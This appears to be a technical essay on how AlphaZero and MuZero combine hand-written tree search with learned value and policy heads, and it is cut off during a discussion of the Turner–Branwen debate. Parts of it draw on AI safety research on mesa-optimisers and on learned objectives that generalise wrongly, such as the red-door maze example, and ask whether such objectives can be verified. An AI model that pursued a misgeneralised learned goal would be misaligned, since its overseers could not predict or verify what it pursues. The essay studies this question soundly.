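# Explicit Search and Learned Value Functions in AlphaZero and MuZero

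## AlphaZero, MuZero and the question of where their objective sits

AlphaZero and MuZero are computer programs that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against themselves, and now play all three at a superhuman level. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, presented AlphaZero in 2017 and MuZero, which also plays Atari video games, in 2019. Both programs choose a move by searching through possible continuations of the game. Engineers wrote the search procedure, but a neural network scores how well a continuation is going. The network is a very long calculation containing millions of numbers that are set by an automatic training process, not by the engineers.

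Because of this division, an observer can trace AlphaZero's ranking of outcomes to a single number that the network outputs. Nobody wrote down what the network has learned to score highly, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

### What the programs do

AlphaZero comes from a line of Go programs that began with AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no advice on how to play well. Its network started with random weights, so its first games were random. After nine hours and 44 million games of training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The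 same algorithm, trained afresh for each game, also beat the leading shogi program and an earlier DeepMind Go program.

MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), searches using a learned model instead of the game's rules. The model predicts what matters for choosing a move. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and outscored the best previous Atari program in 42 of 57 games.

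### One position and the terms it needs

One position from the Stockfish match can illustrate most of the terms. After six moves each, nothing has been captured, both kings have castled, and AlphaZero, playing White, has 34 legal moves. It pushes a pawn to d5, which a black pawn, knight and bishop all guard, and Stockfish takes the pawn. By the tenth move White is still a pawn down, but has a knight on f5, near the black king, and an open diagonal for one of its bishops. AlphaZero made this sacrifice in three of the ten games that Silver and colleagues printed, and won one of them in 70 moves.

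The *state* is the position as the network receives it. In chess, it includes the current placement of the pieces, the seven preceding positions, the castling rights, and counters for the rules on repetition and lack of progress.

*Reward* is the signal that defines success. In chess it is the result of the game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given once, at the end. Neither the push to d5 nor the loss of the pawn produces any reward, positive or negative. In Atari the reward is the points scored, which can come at any moment.

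*Value* is the expected total future reward from a state, given how play will continue. Suppose that White, after the sacrifice, would win 40 games in 100, draw 50 and lose 10. The value for White is then 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes value as the expected return of a fixed *policy*, a rule that gives each available move a probability. The same position can therefore have a different value when AlphaZero plays both sides from there than when two beginners do.

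One network both estimates the value of a state and proposes moves. It processes the state through shared layers, then splits into two branches called *heads*. The *value head* outputs one number, the estimated value. The *policy head* outputs a probability for each possible move. For chess it has 4,672 slots, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero, which leaves 34 moves in the example.

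AlphaZero chooses its moves through a search method called *Monte Carlo tree search*, not directly from either head's output. The search runs many *simulations* from the current position, 800 per move during training. Each simulation follows a line of moves to a position that the search has not yet examined, evaluates it with the value head, and uses the result to update the running averages of the moves that led there. A formula chooses which line to follow next by weighing these averages against the policy head's probabilities and the number of earlier visits. In match play, AlphaZero makes the move with the most visits. The search keeps exploring a sacrifice like the one on d5 if the positions several moves later, with the pawn gone, score well enough.

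AlphaZero generates its training data through *self-play*, in which it plays both sides of a game. When the game ends, training moves the value head's output for each position closer to the final result, and the policy head's probabilities closer to the share of visits that each move received in the search. The adjusted network then guides the next games.

Researchers often study the trained network with a *probe*, a simple model that they train to predict a *concept* from the network's internal activity. A concept here is any function that assigns a number to a position, such as material balance, which is zero before the push to d5 and minus one for White on move ten. If a probe can predict that number, the network encodes it in some form, but this doesn't show whether the value head uses it.

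### Who made which part

Silver and colleagues report that, besides the rules, they gave AlphaZero only three things specific to its games: a grid-shaped encoding of boards and moves, the typical number of legal moves (which sets the amount of random noise in self-play), and a maximum length after which a chess or shogi game counts as a draw. Engineers also wrote the search and chose the network's shape and the training targets.

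| Part | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Search procedure | Engineers | Engineers |
| Reward that training uses | The game's rules | The game's rules or score |
| Consequences of a move inside the search | The game's rules | Training |
| Score of an unfinished game inside the search | Training (value head) | Training (value head) |
| Score of a finished game inside the search | The game's rules | Training (value head) |
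| Suggested moves | Training (policy head) | Training (policy head) |

The two-part layout is much older than either program. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, in which a search function looks ahead and an evaluation function scores each position. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had this layout, and so did the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero faced. People could read Stockfish's evaluation function, which was a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. After the sacrifice on d5, a programmer could have looked up how much the missing pawn lowered White's score and which features, if any, made up for it. AlphaZero keeps the layout but replaces that sum with a neural network, which a person cannot read.

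When AlphaZero's search reaches a checkmate, the score comes from the rules instead of the value head (see the table's fifth row). The real objective therefore enters the search wherever a line of play reaches the end of the game. In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues use the network's prediction even for finished positions, so every score in the search tree is learned.

Developers still build on AlphaZero's design. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero follows it, and the 2025 release notes for LeelaChessZero's *lc0 v0.32.0* describe modes that play from the value head alone or from the policy head alone. For version 19 of Stockfish, Leela's old rival, the developers used a strong Leela network in 2026 to rescore the hundreds of billions of positions on which they train their own network. In Go, volunteers contribute computing power to the public training run of KataGo, an open-source self-play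 engine whose site was still posting updates in September 2026. Outside games, AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind (2024) describes it as a pre-trained language model coupled with the AlphaZero algorithm. Together with a geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the method. Another proof-finding system, *Aristotle* (2025), also runs Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value function, and uses one model for both the policy and the value.

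### Optimisers by design

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through a space of options, such as moves or plans, for those that do well by an objective function the system explicitly represents. The definition is about internal structure, so a system's behaviour cannot settle whether it qualifies. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but is not an optimiser, because it runs no search itself and was designed by a person who did.

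AlphaZero meets this definition by construction. The options are lines of play, the search is a piece of code, and the scores come from the value head or, at the end of a game, from the rules. Hubinger and colleagues cite the Go, chess and shogi programs as cases where people deliberately built an optimiser, using a hard-coded tree search with learned heuristics. Hubinger made the same point about MuZero in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that the objective its search pursues is a learned value network. The word "explicitly" needs some care here because, although anyone can feed in a position and read off a number, the function that produces the number is spread across millions of weights.

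Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about a different case, which they call a mesa-optimiser. This is an optimiser that training produces inside a network although nobody wrote one. Its objective would be whatever happened to work during training. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made this distinction in a comment on the forum post *a mesa optimization perspective on ai valence and moral*. He wrote that AlphaGo has a human-created optimiser, its tree search, and that people do not normally call that a mesa-optimiser.

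Byrnes also considered whether the network that the search consults might itself perform a second search. He suspected not, because a network already inside a search would gain little from developing its own, but he admitted that he could not prove it. The other commenter replied that a value network trained to predict the outcomes of search-guided games might well learn to do some searching itself, and Byrnes conceded the point. AlphaZero's value head is trained on such outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues lean towards Byrnes's first answer, suggesting that hard-coded search might make learned search less useful.

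Most trained networks have no hand-written search, and researchers dispute whether they contain any search at all. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could favour search because it is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour and copes well with new situations. The post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues the opposite. Hubinger and colleagues also guessed that a plain network good enough at chess would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go program without search during training, but playing strength alone could not show whether such a program searches internally. When the host of AXRP asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimisers, Hubinger said he had no idea, but guessed that most were not.

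### From location to verification

That dispute does not arise for AlphaZero and MuZero, at least for their main search, but there is still a question about what their objective contains. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red, with a reward for reaching a door. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things would behave identically in those mazes, but differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The same doubt applies to the value head. Training compares its output with real results only on positions from self-play, and many different functions could fit those results about equally well while disagreeing on other positions. If the value head gave White 0.3 after the sacrifice on d5, the number might depend on the knight near the king, the open diagonal, or some pattern that chess players have no name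 for.

Identifying the objective also requires knowing how the rest of the system uses the score. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described a deliberately silly program to Hubinger. It has a variable called "my_utility", which measures the length of a path through a maze, and a routine called "my_maximizer", which picks the minimum. Someone who looked only at the variable would conclude that the program seeks long paths, when it actually finds the shortest one. Hubinger agreed that the program's real objective is the negative of the variable's value. In AlphaZero, the value head affects the choice of move through the search, and the policy head influences which positions the search examines.

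An *objective module* is a component with a known location whose output ranks outcomes for the rest of the system, such as the value head. *Verification* means establishing, to a stated standard, what a system will pursue, including in untested situations. If having an objective module ever makes verification easy, it should do so in chess, where the reward fits in one line and the whole environment is a board of 64 squares. Has anyone verified what AlphaZero and MuZero pursue, or only located their objective modules?

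## How tree search turns value estimates into moves

The value head scores positions, but AlphaZero chooses its move by visit count. The value head's influence on play therefore depends on how the search turns scores into visits, and on how much the policy head and the rules of the game also affect those counts.

AlphaZero uses almost the same search procedure as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind published earlier in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the procedure step by step.

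### One simulation

The search builds a tree of positions. The current position is the *root*, and each legal move is a branch to the position it produces. The tree starts with only the root, and each simulation normally adds one position.

A simulation starts with *selection*. The program scores every legal move in the root and follows the one with the highest score. It does the same in the next position, and the next, until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, called a *leaf*. The score of a move a in a position s is

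Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN(s,b) / (1 + N(s,a))

where

- N(s,a) is the visit count of the move, the number of earlier simulations that played a in position s;
- ΣN(s,b) is the sum of the visit counts of all legal moves b in that position;
- Q(s,a) is the average of the values that those earlier simulations brought back through the move, or 0 if there were none;
- P(s,a) is the *prior*, the probability that the policy head gives the move;
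- c is a constant, chosen by the engineers, that sets how much the prior counts against the average.

The term after the plus sign is an exploration bonus. It is largest for moves to which the policy head gives a high probability, and it shrinks each time the search visits the move, because N(s,a) is in the denominator. While the search visits other moves, the bonus grows again slowly, with the square root of the total visit count. In MuZero, which shares AlphaZero's constants in board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues also let c increase slowly with the number of visits. The value of c starts at 1.25 and is only about 1.29 after 800 visits, but would be about 7.5 after ten million.

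*Expansion* and *evaluation* happen together. The program adds the leaf to the tree and runs the network on it once. The policy head supplies the priors for the leaf's legal moves, which all start with N = 0 and Q = 0. The value head supplies one number, v.

In the next step, the *backup*, the program retraces the path to the root, adds one to the visit count of every move on it, and includes v in each move's average, Q(s,a). Because a position that is good for White is equally bad for Black, v changes sign at every step. Q(s,a) therefore always measures how good the move is for the player choosing in position s.

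In a match, AlphaZero plays the root move with the most visits when the simulations run out. In self-play, it picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits, which makes the games more varied. After moving, AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the tree below the move it played, with its statistics, and starts the next search from there.

### Two moves by hand

Suppose White has two legal moves, A and B, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. Every leaf the search reaches through A has a value of 0.10 for White, and every leaf it reaches through B has a value of 0.40. In a real search the values would differ from leaf to leaf, but fixing them here keeps the arithmetic simple. We set c to 1 and use the prior to break the tie at the start.

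| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move visited | Visits so far (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.300 | A | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.430 | 0.424 | A | 3, 0 |
| 4 | 0.403 | 0.520 | B | 3, 1 |
| 5 | 0.450 | 0.700 | B | 3, 2 |
| 6 | 0.491 | 0.624 | B | 3, 3 |
| 7 | 0.529 | 0.584 | B | 3, 4 |
| 8 | 0.563 | 0.559 | A | 4, 4 |
| 9 | 0.496 | 0.570 | B | 4, 5 |
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.550 | B | 4, 6 |

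The first three simulations go to A because of its higher prior. In the second, A scores 0.10 + 0.7 × √1 / 2 = 0.45, while B has no average yet and scores 0.3 × √1 / 1 = 0.30. By the fourth simulation, B's bonus has grown to 0.3 × √3 = 0.52, so the search tries B. The value head's estimate of 0.40 becomes B's average, and B gets five of the remaining six visits. AlphaZero therefore plays B, even though the policy head gave A the higher prior.

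After five simulations, B's average value was already four times A's, but A still had more visits, three to two, so the search would have played A.

Suppose the value head rates the leaves behind B at −0.20 instead of 0.40, and nothing else changes. The first four simulations are the same as before, because these values have no effect until the search visits B. In the fifth, B scores −0.20 + 0.3 × √4 / 2 = 0.10 against 0.45 for A. A gets this visit and all the others through the tenth, and wins by nine visits to one. B would not get a second visit until the thirteenth simulation. Lowering the value estimates behind B is therefore enough to switch the search's choice from B to A.

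### Averages and finished games

When selection reaches a checkmate or a draw, AlphaZero backs up the true result instead of an estimate. Each later simulation that reaches the same finished game adds that result to the averages again.

AlphaZero still averages a true result with the estimates around it. Traditional chess programs instead use *minimax*, which assumes that each player chooses the best continuation and gives a position the value of that continuation. In the table's example, minimax would value the root at 0.40, while the average of AlphaZero's ten simulations is 0.28 because it includes the four visits to the worse move.

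The difference is larger when the search discovers something late. Suppose White is considering a move that lets Black checkmate at once, but the policy head gives the mating reply a low prior. The first nine visits go to other replies, with an average value of +0.5 for White, and the tenth finds the mate. Minimax would immediately set the value of White's move to −1, but AlphaZero's average drops only to +0.35. Black's average for the mating reply is now +1, the highest possible, so most further simulations that reach this position will choose it. If thirty more end in mate, the average for White's move falls to −0.66.

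In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues argue that minimax carries a neural network's largest error up to the root, whereas errors tend to cancel out in an average over many positions. This is convincing for errors that point in different directions, but averaging does not remove a bias that all the leaves share. If the value head overrated every position with a white knight on f5 by 0.1, a line of play that keeps the knight there would look 0.1 too good, whether the search ran eight simulations or eight hundred.

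Earlier Go programs used more results from finished games in their searches. "Monte Carlo" in the method's name refers to *rollouts*, in which the program plays quick, partly random moves from the leaf to the end of the game and records who won. The versions of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol combined rollouts with a value network, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped the rollouts. A rollout's result is a poor guide to good play, but the rules of the game determine it. Without rollouts, a simulation that stops before the end of the game returns only the network's estimate.

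The final result used in training can differ slightly from the one used in a match. AlphaGo Zero's search and training used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the Go rules that gives a definite score to any final board, while its tournament games used Chinese rules. AlphaGo Zero also resigned self-play games when the search's own values indicated that it had lost, so the end of those games depended on its estimates. Silver and colleagues had the program play a tenth of its self-play games to the end, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games it could have won.

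### How little of the tree the search covers

If the search were large enough, true results would dominate the averages. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this kind of search converges on the minimax value of a two-player game as the number of simulations grows without limit, at which point the value head's estimates would no longer matter. Actual searches are far too small for this to happen.

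In their paper on the original AlphaGo, Silver, Nham and colleagues (2016) estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, and that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. A full tree would have roughly 35^80 lines of play in chess, a 124-digit number, and 250^150 in Go, a 360-digit number.

In chess, each *ply*, a single move by one player, multiplies the number of positions by 35, giving 35 positions after one ply and 1,225 after two. AlphaZero's 800 simulations per training move are too few to visit every position after just White's move and Black's reply. Go has 250 positions after one ply, 62,500 after two and 15,625,000 after three, so even ten million simulations could not visit every position three plies deep.

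In its matches against Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute per move, enough to search 4.8 million positions at 80,000 a second. Four plies of chess contain about 1.5 million positions and five contain 52.5 million, so a search spread evenly across all moves would run out of time during the fifth ply.

AlphaZero searches some moves more than others. If the priors and averages narrowed each position down to three serious moves, 800 simulations would fill five plies and more than half of the sixth. The search reaches this depth by leaving out nearly every other move, and it is still shallow compared with the length of a game. When AlphaZero pushed its pawn to d5 on move seven of the game described earlier, the win was more than sixty moves away. A few lines with terrible play might have reached checkmate within the search, but almost all the numbers behind the decision must have come from the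 value head.

Near the end of a game, with few pieces left and a mate close by, many simulations reach a finished game, so much of the average comes from results determined by the rules. In Go, two passes in a row end the game, so a line can reach a true score at any stage, though that score is usually a poor guide to normal play. For most of a game, then, AlphaZero's search picks moves that lead to positions the value head rates highly a few plies later. The search can check those ratings only by looking further ahead with the same value head.

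### What the visit counts optimise

The policy head also influences the visit counts, and the way it combines with the value estimates can be described exactly. The engineers who designed the selection formula adapted it from earlier work on exploration rather than deriving it from a stated goal. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) shows that the formula nevertheless comes close to solving a well-defined problem.

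The problem is to divide a budget of attention among the legal moves. Let y(a) be the share that goes to move a, with all shares adding up to 1. The best division is the one that maximises

Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first term is the average value of the moves, weighted by their shares, so maximising it alone would give the entire share to the move with the highest Q. The second is a penalty for moving away from the priors, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Optimisation with such a penalty is called *regularised*. The penalty's weight is λ = c · √N / (k + N), where N is the number of simulations so far and k is the number of legal moves. Once N is well above k, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

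The solution gives each move the share λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is set so that the shares add up to 1. A move gets a larger share if its prior P(a) is high or its average value Q(a) is close to the best. If all the averages are equal, the shares equal the priors.

To link this to the search, Grill and colleagues replace y with the actual visit shares, adding one visit to each move's count to avoid dividing by zero. They then work out which move's count should go up next to increase the total fastest. This is always the move with the highest score in AlphaZero's selection formula, so every simulation is a small step towards the solution. If the solution stayed fixed, no move's share would be off by more than (k − 1)/(k + N), which is about four percentage points for 35 moves and 800 simulations. In a real search, the solution shifts as the averages change, so this figure is only a guide.

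In the example with two moves, the visit shares are close to the solution. After ten simulations, the solution is 42% for A and 58% for B, while the shares, including the extra visits, are 5/12 and 7/12, or 41.7% and 58.3%. With B's value lowered to −0.20, the solution is 85% for A and 15% for B, and the shares are 83% and 17%.

The same equation shows that B's average value must exceed A's by 0.8 × λ to offset A's higher prior and give the two moves equal shares of the visits. After ten simulations the required lead is 0.21, and B's actual lead of 0.30 is enough. After 800 simulations the required lead is only 0.03, and B would have about 92% of the visits. So when the search has examined both moves properly, the value estimates determine the choice unless they are nearly equal, in which case the priors do.

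The search can miss a winning move if the policy head gives it a low enough prior. Suppose a third move, C, has a prior of 0.003 and wins immediately. Until its first visit, C has Q = 0 and a score of 0.003 × √N. The search won't visit C until this score exceeds B's, which never falls below 0.40 once B has been visited. That takes about 18,000 simulations. In a search of 800, the policy head has in effect ruled C out, because the search never reaches the point of applying the value head or the game's rules to it.

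How soon the search tries an unlikely move depends on the value it gives to unvisited moves. In AlphaGo Zero this value is 0, halfway between a loss and a win. Grill and colleagues describe a more pessimistic version that starts an unvisited move at the lowest average anywhere in the tree, which delays unlikely moves even longer. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero softens the effect by replacing a quarter of each prior at the root with random noise, so that any move has some chance of a visit.

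Grill and colleagues list this neglect of unlikely moves among the weaknesses of choosing by visit count. Another is the delay seen in the table, where B had the better average for several simulations before it had more visits. A third is that visit shares are coarse, since five visits can produce only a few different shares. All three matter most when there are few simulations. The researchers tested this by replacing the visit shares with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero. With five simulations per move, the modified program learned faster and scored much higher in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. With about 24 or more, the two versions performed similarly. The experiments covered Atari games and simulated robots, not chess or Go, but the mathematical result is about the selection formula, so it also applies to AlphaZero.

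A strong prior also helps by making a deep search computationally feasible. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's prior steers the search towards actions for which the learned model is more accurate.

The policy head cannot play at full strength by itself. When Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero's network play its most probable move without any search, it reached an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. With search, it reached 5,185. Even a 200-point gap means the stronger side wins about three games in four.

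The policy head depends on the value head because it is trained on visit counts from earlier searches, which used the value head's estimates at the time. If the value head underrated a kind of sacrifice early in training, the searches gave such moves few visits and the policy head learned low priors for them. A later value head might rate the resulting positions correctly, but its estimates can't affect the choice of move until a simulation reaches one of those positions.

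## Whether the value head states a goal or a forecast

During a search, AlphaZero tries to maximise the value head's output, so moves that lead to high-scoring positions get more visits. In training, the same output is a prediction that can be too high or too low. The search therefore uses a forecast as a goal, and the two roles agree only where the forecast is right.

### What the loss asks of the network

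Training changes the network's weights so as to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs were. For one position from a self-play game, AlphaZero's loss is

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

where

- z is the final result of the game for the player to move, +1, 0 or −1;
- v is the value head's output for the position;
- π is the list of visit shares that the search gave the legal moves, and p is the policy head's list of probabilities for the same moves;
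- θ stands for all the weights of the network, and λ is a small constant.

Silver and colleagues call the constant c. The version with λ is from Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, and it avoids a clash with the c of the selection formula. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty weight in Grill and colleagues' analysis of the search.)

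The first term is the squared error of the value head. In the earlier example of the position after the pawn sacrifice, White would win 40 games in 100, draw 50 and lose 10. If the value head outputs 0.3, its squared error is 0.49 when White wins, 0.09 when the game is drawn and 1.69 when White loses, which averages 0.41. An output of 0.5 or 0.1 would average 0.45. The average result, 0.3, gives the lowest average squared error, so this term pushes the value head towards the expected result. Even a perfect forecast has an average squared error of 0.41 here, because no single number can match wins, draws and losses at once.

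The second term is the *cross-entropy* between the visit shares and the policy head's probabilities, −Σ π(a) log p(a). In the earlier example, the policy head gave move A 0.7 and move B 0.3, and the search visited A four times and B six times. The cross-entropy is 0.87. It would fall to its minimum of 0.67 if the policy head output the visit shares, 0.4 and 0.6. This term doesn't include the result of the game, so training on it raises a move's probability when the move's visit share is higher than that probability, whether or not the player went on to win.

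The third term adds up the squares of all the weights. This penalizes large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit chance features of individual games.

The loss trains the value head to forecast the game's result, and winning does not itself reduce the loss. If the head rated every position +1, its squared error would be 4 for each position that the player to move went on to lose, while correctly predicting the defeat would give an error of zero. AlphaZero's chess training applied this loss over 700,000 steps, each with 4,096 positions. The preference for winning comes from the search, which picks moves with favourable forecasts.

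### Three things in one number

Silver and colleagues describe the value head's output as an estimate of the expected outcome. Written out in full, a correct estimate is

v(s) = Σ u(o) · Pr(o | s, rules, players)

where the sum runs over the possible results o, and u(o) is the number that stands for each result. The formula combines what counts as success, how the game unfolds and how the players play.

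Engineers decide what counts as success. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, since its Go games could not be drawn. AlphaZero's scale puts a draw halfway between a loss and a win, so a certain draw is worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing. A tournament that awarded three points for a win and one for a draw would need a different scale. The engineers also limited the length of training games, and a game that reaches the limit is scored 0, as a draw, even if one side would have won had play continued under the rules of chess.

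An experimenter can see the effect of the rules by keeping the pieces in place and changing another part of the input. AlphaZero's chess input includes a counter of moves without progress, and the game is a draw when it reaches 50. A winning endgame that needs ten more such moves is worth close to +1 with the counter at zero and close to 0 with the counter at 49. If the value head's output dropped accordingly, the head would have learned something about how this rule ends games.

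The correct forecast depends on the players because AlphaZero trains on results from its own self-play, where short searches and deliberate randomness lead to some mistakes. Suppose White has one winning move, which AlphaZero plays 99 times in 100 during self-play, and every other move loses. The correct forecast is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. For two perfect players it would be 1, and for beginners it might be negative.

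A single output is not enough to recover these three parts. A value of 0.3 over 100 games fits 40 wins, 50 draws and 10 losses, but also 30 wins and 70 draws, or 65 wins and 35 losses. Separating the parts takes either an experiment that varies one while holding the others fixed, or a network that outputs them separately.

### Engines with a hand-written utility

The value head in Leela Chess Zero's newer networks outputs three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss, and the search code combines them. The standard score is the probability of winning minus that of losing, as in AlphaZero, but according to the engine's documentation, a user can change what a draw is worth. A setting of 0 gives the standard score, and −1 makes a draw as bad for White as a loss.

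Consider White's choice between two lines of play, with a draw worth either 0 or −0.5.

| Line | Win | Draw | Loss | Score if a draw is worth 0 | Score if a draw is worth −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Sharp | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.075 |

The forecast is the same in both columns of scores, but the preferred line changes from the quiet one to the sharp one. Changing the value assigned to a draw therefore changes the goal without changing the network. In AlphaZero this would require new training, because its value head outputs only a single number for each line, 0.30 and 0.25.

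Leela's *contempt* setting makes the engine assume a rating advantage over its opponent and shift its win, draw and loss probabilities to match. Each result is still worth the same, but the forecast is now for a game between players of unequal strength. An engine set to assume a weak opponent may avoid a draw, as may one set to value draws less, so an observer could not tell from that decision alone which setting the user had changed.

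KataGo includes the score in its goal, along with winning. Its network predicts both the chance of winning and the final score in points, and its configuration file lists separate weights for them. The default weight is 1 for winning and losing, 0.1 for a *static* score term, which measures the lead from zero, and 0.3 for a *dynamic* one, which measures it from roughly the score the engine currently predicts. Each score term levels off for large margins, so the two together can add or subtract at most 0.4. Suppose one line wins 95% of the time by a little and another wins 93% of the time by a lot. The win-and-loss term gives them 0.90 and 0.86. If the score terms add 0.05 to the first and 0.15 to the second, the totals are 0.95 and 1.01, so KataGo prefers the second line even though it is less likely to win.

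Anyone can read this exchange rate in the configuration file, but the file shows only how the engine will use a forecast. The network's predictions remain as opaque as AlphaZero's. The score term also affects these predictions over time because KataGo uses it in self-play too, so its winning chances are forecasts about players that give a little weight to points.

In *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) tested the common belief that training an AlphaZero-like program on the final margin works badly, and found evidence for it. They attribute this to uncertainty. A Go program that maximises the margin against best play also wins every game that can be won, but when forecasts are uncertain, maximising the margin and maximising the chance of winning can favour different moves. To maximise its chance of winning, a program should pick moves that make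 the final score more variable when it is behind and less variable when it is ahead. Maximising the average margin doesn't reward either adjustment.

### The reward that a jump implies

In board games, no reward arrives before the end. This gives a way to check value estimates without knowing who is really winning.

Write V(s) for the value of a position from White's point of view, count a finished game at its result, and let both players play perfectly. The best move then leads to a position s′ with the same value as s, because the rules pay nothing along the way and a perfect player was going to choose that move anyway. The *implied reward* of a move is the change in value that it brings:

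r = V(s′) − V(s)

With correct values, r is 0 for every best move. Suppose the value head rates a position +0.98 for White, White plays the best move, the game continues, and the value head rates the new position −0.98. The implied reward is r = −0.98 − 0.98 = −1.96. A search that ranks positions by these outputs would treat the move as carrying a 1.96-point penalty for White. The rules contain no such penalty, and the largest they allow is 1, for losing the game.

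The true value is the same before and after the move, so at least one of the estimates is wrong, and their errors add up to at least 1.96. If the position is a win for White, nearly all of the error is in the second estimate. If it is a loss, nearly all of it is in the first. If it is a draw, each estimate is off by 0.98.

Solved games show what correct values look like. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares an AlphaZero-style program with an exact solver for Connect Four. The solver's score is positive for a forced win, negative for a forced loss and zero for a forced draw, and it is larger for quicker wins. The paper prints the moves of one 39-move game in which the program plays both sides. The exact score changes at eight moves, all of which the solver marks as mistakes. Neither side errs in the last seventeen moves, and the score stays at 2 in favour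 of the eventual winner.

The check needs more care with players who make mistakes, because a correct forecast for them stays constant only on average. In the position where self-play finds the winning move 99 times in 100, the value rises from 0.98 to 1 after the right move and drops to −1 after a wrong one. The average change is 0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 × 1.98, which is zero. A sudden drop therefore does not indicate a faulty value head if the player has just blundered. It does indicate a fault if the move was the best available, or if drops outweigh rises over many continuations.

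A program that pursued these implied rewards over complete games would rank those games by their results. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving z − V(start), the result minus the estimate for the first position. Since every game starts from the same position, V(start) doesn't affect the ranking, and the −1.96 would change nothing for a program that always searched to the end. For a search that stops earlier, the total is V(leaf) − V(start), which depends on where the search stops. If it stops just before the jump, the program steers towards the +0.98. If it goes one move further, the search reaches the −0.98 and the program avoids the line.

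### False belief or different goal

Suppose, as before, that the value head overrates every position with a white knight on f5 by 0.1. One description is that the head has a false belief and forecasts five more wins and five fewer losses per hundred games than White would actually get. Another is that it has a different goal, so it forecasts the results correctly but adds 0.1 because the knight is there.

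The value head outputs the same number for every position whether that number is described as a goal or a forecast. The search receives only the number, so both descriptions predict the same moves, however many simulations it runs. No game AlphaZero could play would distinguish them, so any difference must lie in how the number relates to something else.

Positions at the very end of a game are one place to look for evidence, because almost no play remains to forecast. If White can give mate on the next move, an output well below +1 would be hard to explain as a mistake about how play will continue, though it could still come from a network trained on few such positions. Finished games leave nothing to forecast, but AlphaZero's search never uses the value head on them, so an odd output there would not affect play.

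A second approach is to let White choose between the knight and the win. AlphaZero scores a checkmate found by the search at +1, and the value head's output cannot exceed +1, so no learned bonus for a knight can outrank a mate the search has found. If more simulations show that keeping the knight on f5 leads to a forced loss, the true results gradually replace the inflated estimates in the averages, and the program gives up the square. More search would correct a mistaken forecast in this way, but it would not remove a goal of keeping the knight for its own sake. "False belief" is therefore the more useful description of AlphaZero wherever the search can reach the end of the game, because it correctly predicts the effect of more search. MuZero lacks this correction because its search uses a learned score even for finished positions.

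Further training is a poor test of whether the value head's output is a goal or a forecast. If AlphaZero plays many games with a knight on f5 and the results are worse than the value head's outputs, training will lower those outputs whether the 0.1 came from a belief or a preference.

When the search cannot reach the end of the game, it makes no practical difference whether we call the value head's output a goal or a forecast. AlphaZero will try to get a knight to f5 either way, so anyone predicting its opening play needs to know that the value head adds 0.1 for a knight there.

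### Turner and Branwen on what AlphaZero aims at

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner and the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued over this question on an online forum. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) described reward in modern reinforcement learning as a tool for controlling how training updates a network, and rejected the assumption that such training produces systems that seek reward. Branwen objected in the comments that Turner was treating planning programs such as AlphaZero as an inconvenient exception.

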